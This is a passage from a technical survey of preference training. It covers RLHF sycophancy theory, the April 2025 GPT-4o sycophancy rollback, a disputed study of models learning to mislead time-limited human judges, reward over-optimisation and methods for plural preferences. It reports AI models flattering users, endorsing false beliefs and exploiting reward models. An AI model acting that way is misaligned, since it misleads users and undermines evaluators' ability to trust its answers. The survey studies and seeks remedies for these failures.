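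The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model had strongly favoured the right answer and agreed in only one answer per thousand, the same gap of 0.2 would raise the rate of agreement to about 5% at β = 0.05, not 96%.

The covariance can come from the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer directly determine which kind scores higher. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds in these comparisons favour agreement. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if they win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

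Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence of a bias towards agreement. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Judges may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

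The researchers measured how public reward models score agreement with the user. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The prediction is more impressive because the scores were measured on answers from a different model than the one used for best-of-n sampling.

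This is strong evidence that the reward gap determines the direction of the change. It is weaker evidence that biased labels caused the gap, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer may also give a fluent wrong one a higher score. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so RLHF need not increase sycophancy overall. In the same experiments, however, a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model.

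### The rollback of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

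The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe would produce this result. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If user ratings have half the weight of the main signal, correction still leads by 0.05. If they have 70% of its weight, agreement leads by 0.05, and optimisation favours agreement instead. Users also rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves, and the researchers expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

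OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reported no results from removing one change at a time.

OpenAI's tests show why this kind of failure is hard to catch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. If users' ratings taught the model to agree, collecting more of them was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over such concerns even when user metrics looked good.

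### Answers that convince without being correct

Judges may also reward wrong answers because they can't check them in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long stories (from the QuALITY dataset) or solved programming problems (from the APPS dataset). They reported that RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and argued that this can happen without any developer intending it.

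Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and found that, in the story task, the reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy saw only the opening of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so the reward model was likely to reward arguments that merely sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, each trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

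They then repeated one of the experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. The original paper's first author defended omitting the story, saying that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help checking the arguments.

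The decline in the original experiment depended on the older model or the way the researchers had prompted it, as well as on the missing text. When the critics kept the newer model and its reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. In the programming task, the original experiment had truncated about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, but the critics didn't rerun that training or repeat the tests with people.

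The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval rewards a model for misleading people whenever that is easier than being right. Their rerun suggests that this incentive matters much less when the reward model has the evidence it needs and the policy can earn a high score by being correct.

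### Remedies and how well they work

Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's answers is the most direct response to over-optimisation, because it corrects the reward model on the kind of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the gain by b·d·log k. In the earlier example for reinforcement learning, a second round would raise the gain at 20 nats from about 1.8 to 3.0 points, and adding as much again would take four rounds in total. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. In experiments summarised by Wang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one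 before.

An ensemble of reward models can give a lower reward to answers on which its members disagree, for example by using the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it. Combining reward models, like combining AI judges, doesn't remove a bias they share, such as one in the labels they were all trained on.

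Reward models that reason before scoring are not a reliable remedy either. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which the advantage of these models over those that gave only a verdict shrank, and often reversed, when they were used to train policies.

Early stopping requires no extra training, and Rafailov and colleagues' results show that it can prevent a policy from deteriorating with further training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because neither the learned score nor the DPO loss shows when the policy's answers are best. A developer has to save several versions of the policy and have trusted judges compare their answers. Choosing the version that the judges prefer still keeps any bias they share.

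For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common is

β × log(m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first case in the table, the penalty is 0.2 for every β, exactly the advantage that agreement had. In the second case, at β = 1, it is 0.57, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting one is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. It still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase.

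Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty needs a program that detects both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also assumes that someone can say which beliefs are false, which is reasonable for trivia questions but not for many political ones.

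## What a single score does when several answers are acceptable

On contested questions, judges can disagree with each other even when each one votes consistently, because they want different things. A reward model trained on their votes still gives each answer a single score, which follows a definite rule.

### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. 60% of judges rank them A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often each answer beats the others. The last column gives the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores when judges compare all three pairs equally often, with A's score set to zero.

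| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

When answer A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, but B beats C every time, the fitted scores rank B first and predict that B beats A 58% of the time. B scores higher because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the exact solution at β = 0.1 produces B about 21 times as often as A.

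Pukdee and colleagues showed that the winner also depends on which pairs the judges compare, because the fit weights each pair by how often it appears. A comes first if more than half of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. A also comes first if C never appears. A developer who happens to sample answers like C can therefore change whether the policy learns to give A or B, even though C is nobody's favourite.

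### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or what instructions they received. With hidden context, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer.

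The name comes from a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points per judge, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which is exactly twice each answer's average win rate.

This happens because the best-fitting scores predict the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have had more wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly, so the Borda count is the method's target when pairs are balanced, but it doesn't guarantee how a particular reward model will rank answers.

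B may be the right winner. Every judge ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Whether B is better overall depends on how strongly the judges prefer one answer to another, which their votes don't record. Suppose the minority values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. If the majority values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, the average value is 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the majority instead values B at only 1, A still averages 6 but B falls to 4.6. Both cases produce the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average value.

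Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and lose 1 point of value when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises the average value by 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Giving more weight to intense preferences would help here, but the researchers point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

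A single score works much better when the hidden context behaves like random error. If the context shifts each answer's value independently, and the shifts follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by average value. This helps explain why the method can work despite many mistaken labels on summaries but has trouble with stable differences in what people want.

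Borda counts also give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example above, A's supporters could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B. If they all did this, B's average win rate would drop to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of them did it. Hired labellers have little to gain from misreporting, but an organised group of users rating answers on a political topic might benefit from it.

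Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing standards in real preference data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. Training on both produced a compromise that neither group of labellers had asked for, with the harmful answer scoring higher 25.1% of the time.

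### Two kinds of plural task

Some tasks have several acceptable answers because one person would accept many, as with a poem or a research idea. Others do because different people want different answers, as with politics, manners or how much detail to include. These two kinds of task break different assumptions of the method.

When people want different answers, the Bradley–Terry assumption of one fixed score per answer fails. If half the users want a blunt reply and half want a gentle one, no single score for the blunt reply is right for both. (Some disagreement has other causes, such as the unstable ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found.)

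When one person would accept many answers, the scores may be accurate, but the training objective rests on the false premise that a policy is good if its answers, scored one at a time, do well on average. Ten copies of a good poem count as much as ten different good poems. The KL penalty preserves some variety, but only relative to the reference model.

Suppose the reference model writes ten poems equally often, and readers would enjoy any of them. One is slightly more popular and beats each of the others 55% of the time, a score gap of 0.2. The exact solution produces that poem 45% of the time at β = 0.1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.05. In the second case, the average score rises by only about 0.15, while each of the other nine poems, which readers liked nearly as much, now appears less than 2% of the time.

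Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers. Reward models' scores correlated less well with people's judgements on pairs that people considered similar in quality, and on pairs they disagreed about. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when there is less difference to predict. Even so, the scores are least informative when a policy could give several good answers.

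### Acceptable answers in Malaysia

Asking judges to pick a winner hides whether they would have accepted the loser. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked about acceptability instead. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. If training rewards only "1957", it discards an answer that makes sense to someone from Sabah. (This is an illustration rather than one of the study's results, and a good assistant could simply give both dates.)

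In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about culture, language and public policy. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most judges had approved. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

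The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants marked 625 of the 963 answers as acceptable, or 65%. If each participant had ticked answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. Chua and colleagues argue that participants did not approve answers indiscriminately, because those who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, but random ticking would produce that pattern too. Participants also wrote a reason for each rating, and the reasons the researchers quote are sensible, but these are selected examples.

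The prompts and answers also made multiple approvals likely. The researchers chose topics on which people's backgrounds might matter, and a language model wrote the prompts from online discussions. They intended one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but on sensitive topics the answers often converged on cautious positions, which are easier to accept together. With 20 people and three votes per prompt, the study can't be used to estimate how often Malaysians in general would accept several answers, let alone how often this happens with ordinary requests.

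The study also trained no reward model. Picking one winner per prompt excludes more acceptable answers than fitting scores does, since an answer that most judges like can still score highly without winning. With scores, those answers are lost later, if optimisation turns a small gap between two approved answers into a near-certain choice of one. The study does show that asking about each answer separately can reveal how many a judge would accept, which a forced choice can't.

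### How much variety preference training removes

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how reinforcement learning changes the variety of a model's outputs. They had a 7B LLaMA model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, before and after this training. The summaries written after training were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a test for logical contradictions between them found no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on instruction following showed no clear loss of variety, perhaps because the measures suited short texts better.

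Raising β made the summaries worse and even less varied, so the penalty may not preserve variety in an actual run.

People mostly agree on what makes a good summary, so a loss of variety there may just mean fewer bad summaries. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to separate the loss of bad answers from the loss of variety among good ones. They followed the 7B Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a version after every training stage. The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value.

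| Stage | Models that reason first | Models that answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training. DPO removed a lot of variety from the direct-answer models but little from the reasoning models, which had little left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to narrow data, because two teacher models had written all the reasoning models' supervised examples. The two groups aren't fully comparable, since the direct-answer models started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, but the results show that preference training doesn't account for all the sameness in a finished model's answers.

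Some of the loss of variety came from removing wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of precise instructions and 38% on a set of programming problems. In story writing, variety fell by 63%, while an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. That helps a reader who wants one good story but may not help a magazine that wants a hundred different ones.

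Jiang and colleagues looked for the same effect across finished models. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it can't establish what caused the similarity.

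Unrelated requests are also a weak baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded a similarity of 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

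The critique also confirms that models tend to repeat the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the original study's models to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90% of the answers compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, but nobody has a comparable set of human answers. The critics tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. There is therefore no good estimate of how much more models repeat themselves than people do.

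### Whether a narrow default matters

One reply is that users often want a single default. Someone who asks for a recipe needs only one, and a vegan who is given a recipe with meat can mention being vegan and get another. On this view, a narrow default does little harm as long as a prompt can change it.

The recipe example comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which distinguishes two effects of training: default collapse, where a model rarely expresses other views unless asked, and steerability loss, where it no longer expresses them well even when asked. The reply allows for default collapse but depends on there being no steerability loss.

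Prompting can recover some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five reworded ones, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The rewordings made answers more varied by most measures based on sentence embeddings, and the two strongest reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Up to 45% of answers to the reworded requests were too hard to classify, compared with 20% for the plain request. Rewording can make a model repeat its most common idea less often, but these results don't show that it brings out many new ones.

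For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues tested the reply more directly. They trained models on everyday dilemmas in which each of two actions reflects a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and always trained towards one side. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, with a neutral prompt and with explicit instructions to follow either side.

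With all three methods, the trained side came to dominate the neutral answers, and the models gradually stopped following instructions to take the other side. With DPO and RLHF, they lost more of this steerability when the KL penalty was weaker. Steerability also declined on topics left out of the training. It lasted longer when models answered in their own words, and some models could still argue for a view they no longer selected from two options, though this ability also declined with more training.

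In most failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, rather than refusing to give it. Training them only to recognise which answer expressed which value restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly the same. A developer can therefore keep a narrow default without giving up the ability to change it, but has to test for both.

These experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, usually with unanimous labels, and the researchers don't claim that they represent deployed models. They show that steerability can fail under strong pressure. *Artificial Hivemind* raises the more practical objection that relying on prompts requires users to know how to ask. A developer can add instructions for them, but only for the differences it has anticipated. A vegan knows to mention her diet, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask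 why the assistant left it out.

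## Methods for tasks without a single correct answer

Prompts can restore only the differences that someone thinks to ask for, so several teams have changed the training itself. Their models learn more than one score per answer or are optimized for something other than the highest average score. Many of these methods need information that ordinary preference pairs don't contain.

### What anonymous votes leave out

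*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyzes what different kinds of label can reveal about a pair. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and each judge's score is the average of their choices over many repetitions. The mean of these scores across judges is μ, and their variance is τ. The third quantity, α, is how often judges would say they had no preference if the form let them. The analysis assumes that a judge with no preference picks at random when forced to choose.

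Under this assumption, single anonymous votes determine only μ, however many people vote. If 70% of votes go to A, μ is 0.4. But τ could be 0, if every judge has a 70% chance of choosing A, or 0.84, if 70% of judges always choose A and 30% always choose B. Up to 60% of the votes could also have come from judges with no preference.

Researchers can calculate τ by asking people the same question twice. It is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes her answer. In this example, two people disagree 42% of the time, so if one person changes her answer 22% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.22) = 0.4. Adding a "no preference" button lets researchers measure α directly.

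Saravanan and colleagues suggest personalising when τ is high, asking for more information or abstaining when α is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. Doing this for each pair would require many judgements. With the settings in their simulations, their formula guarantees the right decision on one pair, with 95% confidence, after about 9,000 repeated judgements and 36,000 ordinary votes. The guarantee is very cautious, and the simulations used only 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 repeats, but few preference datasets come near even that. The rule for τ also holds on average across pairs, so a developer could have judges repeat a few hundred comparisons and estimate how much of a whole dataset's disagreement persists, although some of what persists will be repeated error.

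### Rewards with a spread

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training on ordinary preference pairs adjusts both outputs to make the judges' choices more probable. Another version outputs a probability for each of several possible scores.

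Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, even when the reward model predicts a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of that distribution, which for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is m − 2.33s. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.2, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −3.2. The policy therefore learns to avoid answers that some judges might strongly dislike.

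On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The model that predicts several possible scores did so on 32.1% when using their average, but on only 13.4% when using the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from scoring cautiously, since modelling the spread without doing so gave slightly worse results on jailbreak prompts than the ordinary model.

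Cautious scoring can also hurt the people who most need an answer. In the college-advice example, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant is worth 1 point less to 80% of users and 10 points more to the rest. The bottom of that range is −1, so a cautious score favours leaving the grant out, as the majority vote does. A developer can avoid this by using the spread of scores only to find divisive answers and then reading them, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend.

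Preference pairs don't determine how large the spreads are, because means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 predict the same 76% win rate as means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer that exceeds them 84% and 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. An answer that exceeds them 69% and 31% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its spread is 2.

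Their method has three steps:

1. Collect several votes on each pair and record the share for each answer, such as 70% and 30%.
2. Label individual answers as below both thresholds, between them or above both.
3. Train the mean and spread on both kinds of label, using the sum of the two losses with an adjustable weight.

An ordinary 3B reward model trained on MultiPref had 71.7% accuracy on *RewardBench*. Adding a spread raised accuracy to 73.2% without the extra labels and to between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. Half of the extra labels gave most of the benefit. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the new models scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary one.

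These gains probably don't come from measuring disagreement better. Multiplying every mean and spread by ten changes neither the order of the means nor the order of the bottom 1% scores, so the ambiguity that the labels resolve can't by itself cause ranking errors. The models in the comparison also lacked the extra labels, which came from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek's language models. Each label came from comparing one automatic score with the thresholds, so it contained no information about how people differ. Fang and colleagues did find that the method held up during PPO, while the model with a spread but no extra labels soon over-optimised. However, they measured this with a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so the result is better evidence that the method protects against over-optimisation than that it serves people who disagree.

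A normal curve has only one peak, so it can't show that half of the judges love an answer and half hate it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each possible rating its own probability, so the distribution can have two peaks. Its benchmarks only mark one answer in each pair as better, so they don't test whether the peaks match real divisions among people.

Both approaches treat the scores of two answers as independent, but people who dislike a blunt reply may tend to like a gentle one. Learning such patterns requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

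### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of users and then one policy for all of them. The policy maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so it is judged by the group it serves worst. Suppose 80% of users value a blunt reply at 1 and a gentle one at 0, and the other 20% value them the other way round. Maximising the average gives everyone the blunt reply. Without a KL penalty, the MaxMin policy gives each reply half the time. If both groups value a third reply at 0.7, it always gives that one.

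The data must identify who made each choice, and the developer has to decide how many groups to look for. Training then goes as follows:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts all of that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own users, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, improve the policy for that group with PPO, and repeat.

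Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a 7B model. GPT-4 simulated the users from written preferences and also judged the results. The table gives win rates against the untrained model for one of three pairs of groups.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten A users for each B user | 55.1% | 45.1% |

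In all three pairs, MaxMin did at least 10 points better for group B than a single reward model trained on the lopsided data. Its advantage over a single reward model trained on equal groups was 8 points in this pair and 2 to 3 in the others. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The simulated groups were also easy to tell apart, and the method sorted every user correctly by the fourth round.

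A more basic difficulty is that the method compares scores between groups, even though Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score in one group changes none of the predicted preferences, but it can stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. A developer can address this by setting each group's average score for the reference model's answers to zero and comparing how much each group has gained. The groups' scores can still differ in scale. A group whose members choose inconsistently has small score gaps, so its gains look small and it may get priority for that reason alone.

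*MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. It instead proposes mixing the groups' policies after training.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns a set of reward functions without knowing who made each comparison. The functions are fitted to match the split in people's votes on each pair, so if 60% of people prefer A, 60% of the functions score A higher. Each function is then used to train a separate policy. Matching the votes doesn't guarantee that each function represents a real person's preferences. For example, if half of the judges prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, anonymous votes don't show whether the same people prefer both.

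### One person's taste, and the risk of flattery

A developer can train a reward model for a single person. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for research ideas, where two good researchers can reasonably want to pursue different ideas. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The team trained a separate 27B reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train an 8B policy to write ideas for that rater.

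The reward models learned some preferences specific to the individual researcher. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as the researcher, on requests outside its training data.

| Researcher | Own reward model | The other researcher's | Model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% |

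The two researchers' reward models are nearly interchangeable, at least for PhD 1, so the models mostly learned preferences that the researchers share. The language model's ratings were a poor substitute for either researcher's, but the comparison is uneven because its reward model also received a literature review and theirs did not.

Each researcher compared ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1. PhD 1 preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30, a combined 60% that chance could explain. The three language models each judged 76 pairs and preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 57% to 68% of them. Each model also preferred its own policy's ideas to those from the other two models' policies, but Gu and colleagues report no such test with the researchers. The evidence that personal training changes what a policy writes is therefore stronger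 for the language models than for the humans.

Personal reward models may also learn to favour answers that tell users what they already believe. Suppose half of a service's users believe a false rumour, their prompts don't reveal it, and everyone picks the answer that matches their own belief 60% of the time. In pooled data, these preferences cancel out, so the reward model favours neither answer. A personal reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.4 higher. With β = 0.1, the exact solution then raises the probability of agreeing with the user from 50% to 98%. The pooled model's protection is partly luck, since it would also favour the false answer if most users believed the rumour.

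A natural approach is to personalise only matters of taste and keep a shared standard for facts. A user can decide how much detail she wants or which research topics interest her, but not whether a cited paper exists. *TIGER* partly does this by subtracting points for faults that any researcher should care about.

### Criteria instead of an overall choice

Rubrics and checklists replace "which is better?" with narrower questions. A typical reward is

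R(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + …,

where each c is a score for one criterion and each w is its weight. A developer writes the criteria, has people or a language model score each answer on them, adds up the scores and trains the policy on the total. The method needs no preference pairs, but someone has to choose the criteria and weights.

*TIGER* combines a score from a personal reward model with deductions based on other criteria. A language model marks each idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each point below 4 subtracts 0.25 from the personal score. Ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose up to 2 more points, and ideas in an invalid format lose 2. For example, an idea with a personal score of 4.5 loses 1 point if the language model gives it 2 for novelty, 3 for both feasibility and significance, and 4 for the rest.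 If the idea is 2,500 characters long, it loses another 0.5, leaving 3.0.

Before the personal reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in neutral language, so that the policy gains less from sounding impressive. GRPO then compares eight ideas for the same request.

Gu and colleagues tested each part by removing it alone from the policy trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, and having Terra compare the result with the full version.

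| Removed part | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| The five quality criteria | 69 of 76 times |
| The personal reward model | 51 of 76 times |
| The neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 times |

The shared criteria mattered more than the personal score, even to the judge whose taste that score represented. Perhaps the policy quickly exploits a reward model of taste unless something else keeps its output factual. The result comes from one language model, so it is unclear whether a human researcher would agree.

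Scoring responses on separate criteria moves disagreement about which response is better into the choice of weights. Two people who agree that one summary is more accurate and the other more complete may still prefer different summaries, and adding up the scores picks one for both of them. But the weights are visible, and a developer can change them for a particular user without collecting new labels. Criteria help less with a poem, which a reader may like as a whole for reasons that no list contains. A policy can also learn to satisfy each criterion mechanically, as with any other learned reward.

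### Nash learning: a policy that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores for single answers. They look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory. No rival policy beats it more than half the time.

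Preferences among three answers can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A policy that always gives A then loses two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C. The solution is a policy that gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, always giving A wins 1/2 of the comparisons with A, 2/3 of those with B and 1/3 of those with C, which averages to 1/2. The same holds for B and C, so no policy can beat the mixture more than half the time.

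The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a model that always gives C wins 62% of comparisons against it.

Nash learning uses ordinary preference pairs, but trains a model that reads both answers and predicts which one people prefer. The algorithm Nash-MD then repeats these steps:

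1. The current policy writes an answer.
2. A rival, formed by averaging the log-probabilities of the current policy and the reference model with chosen weights, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that the first answer wins.
4. The update raises the first answer's probability if this chance, after a KL penalty, exceeds one half, and lowers it otherwise.

Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when every answer's probability can change separately. Many earlier algorithms guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory.

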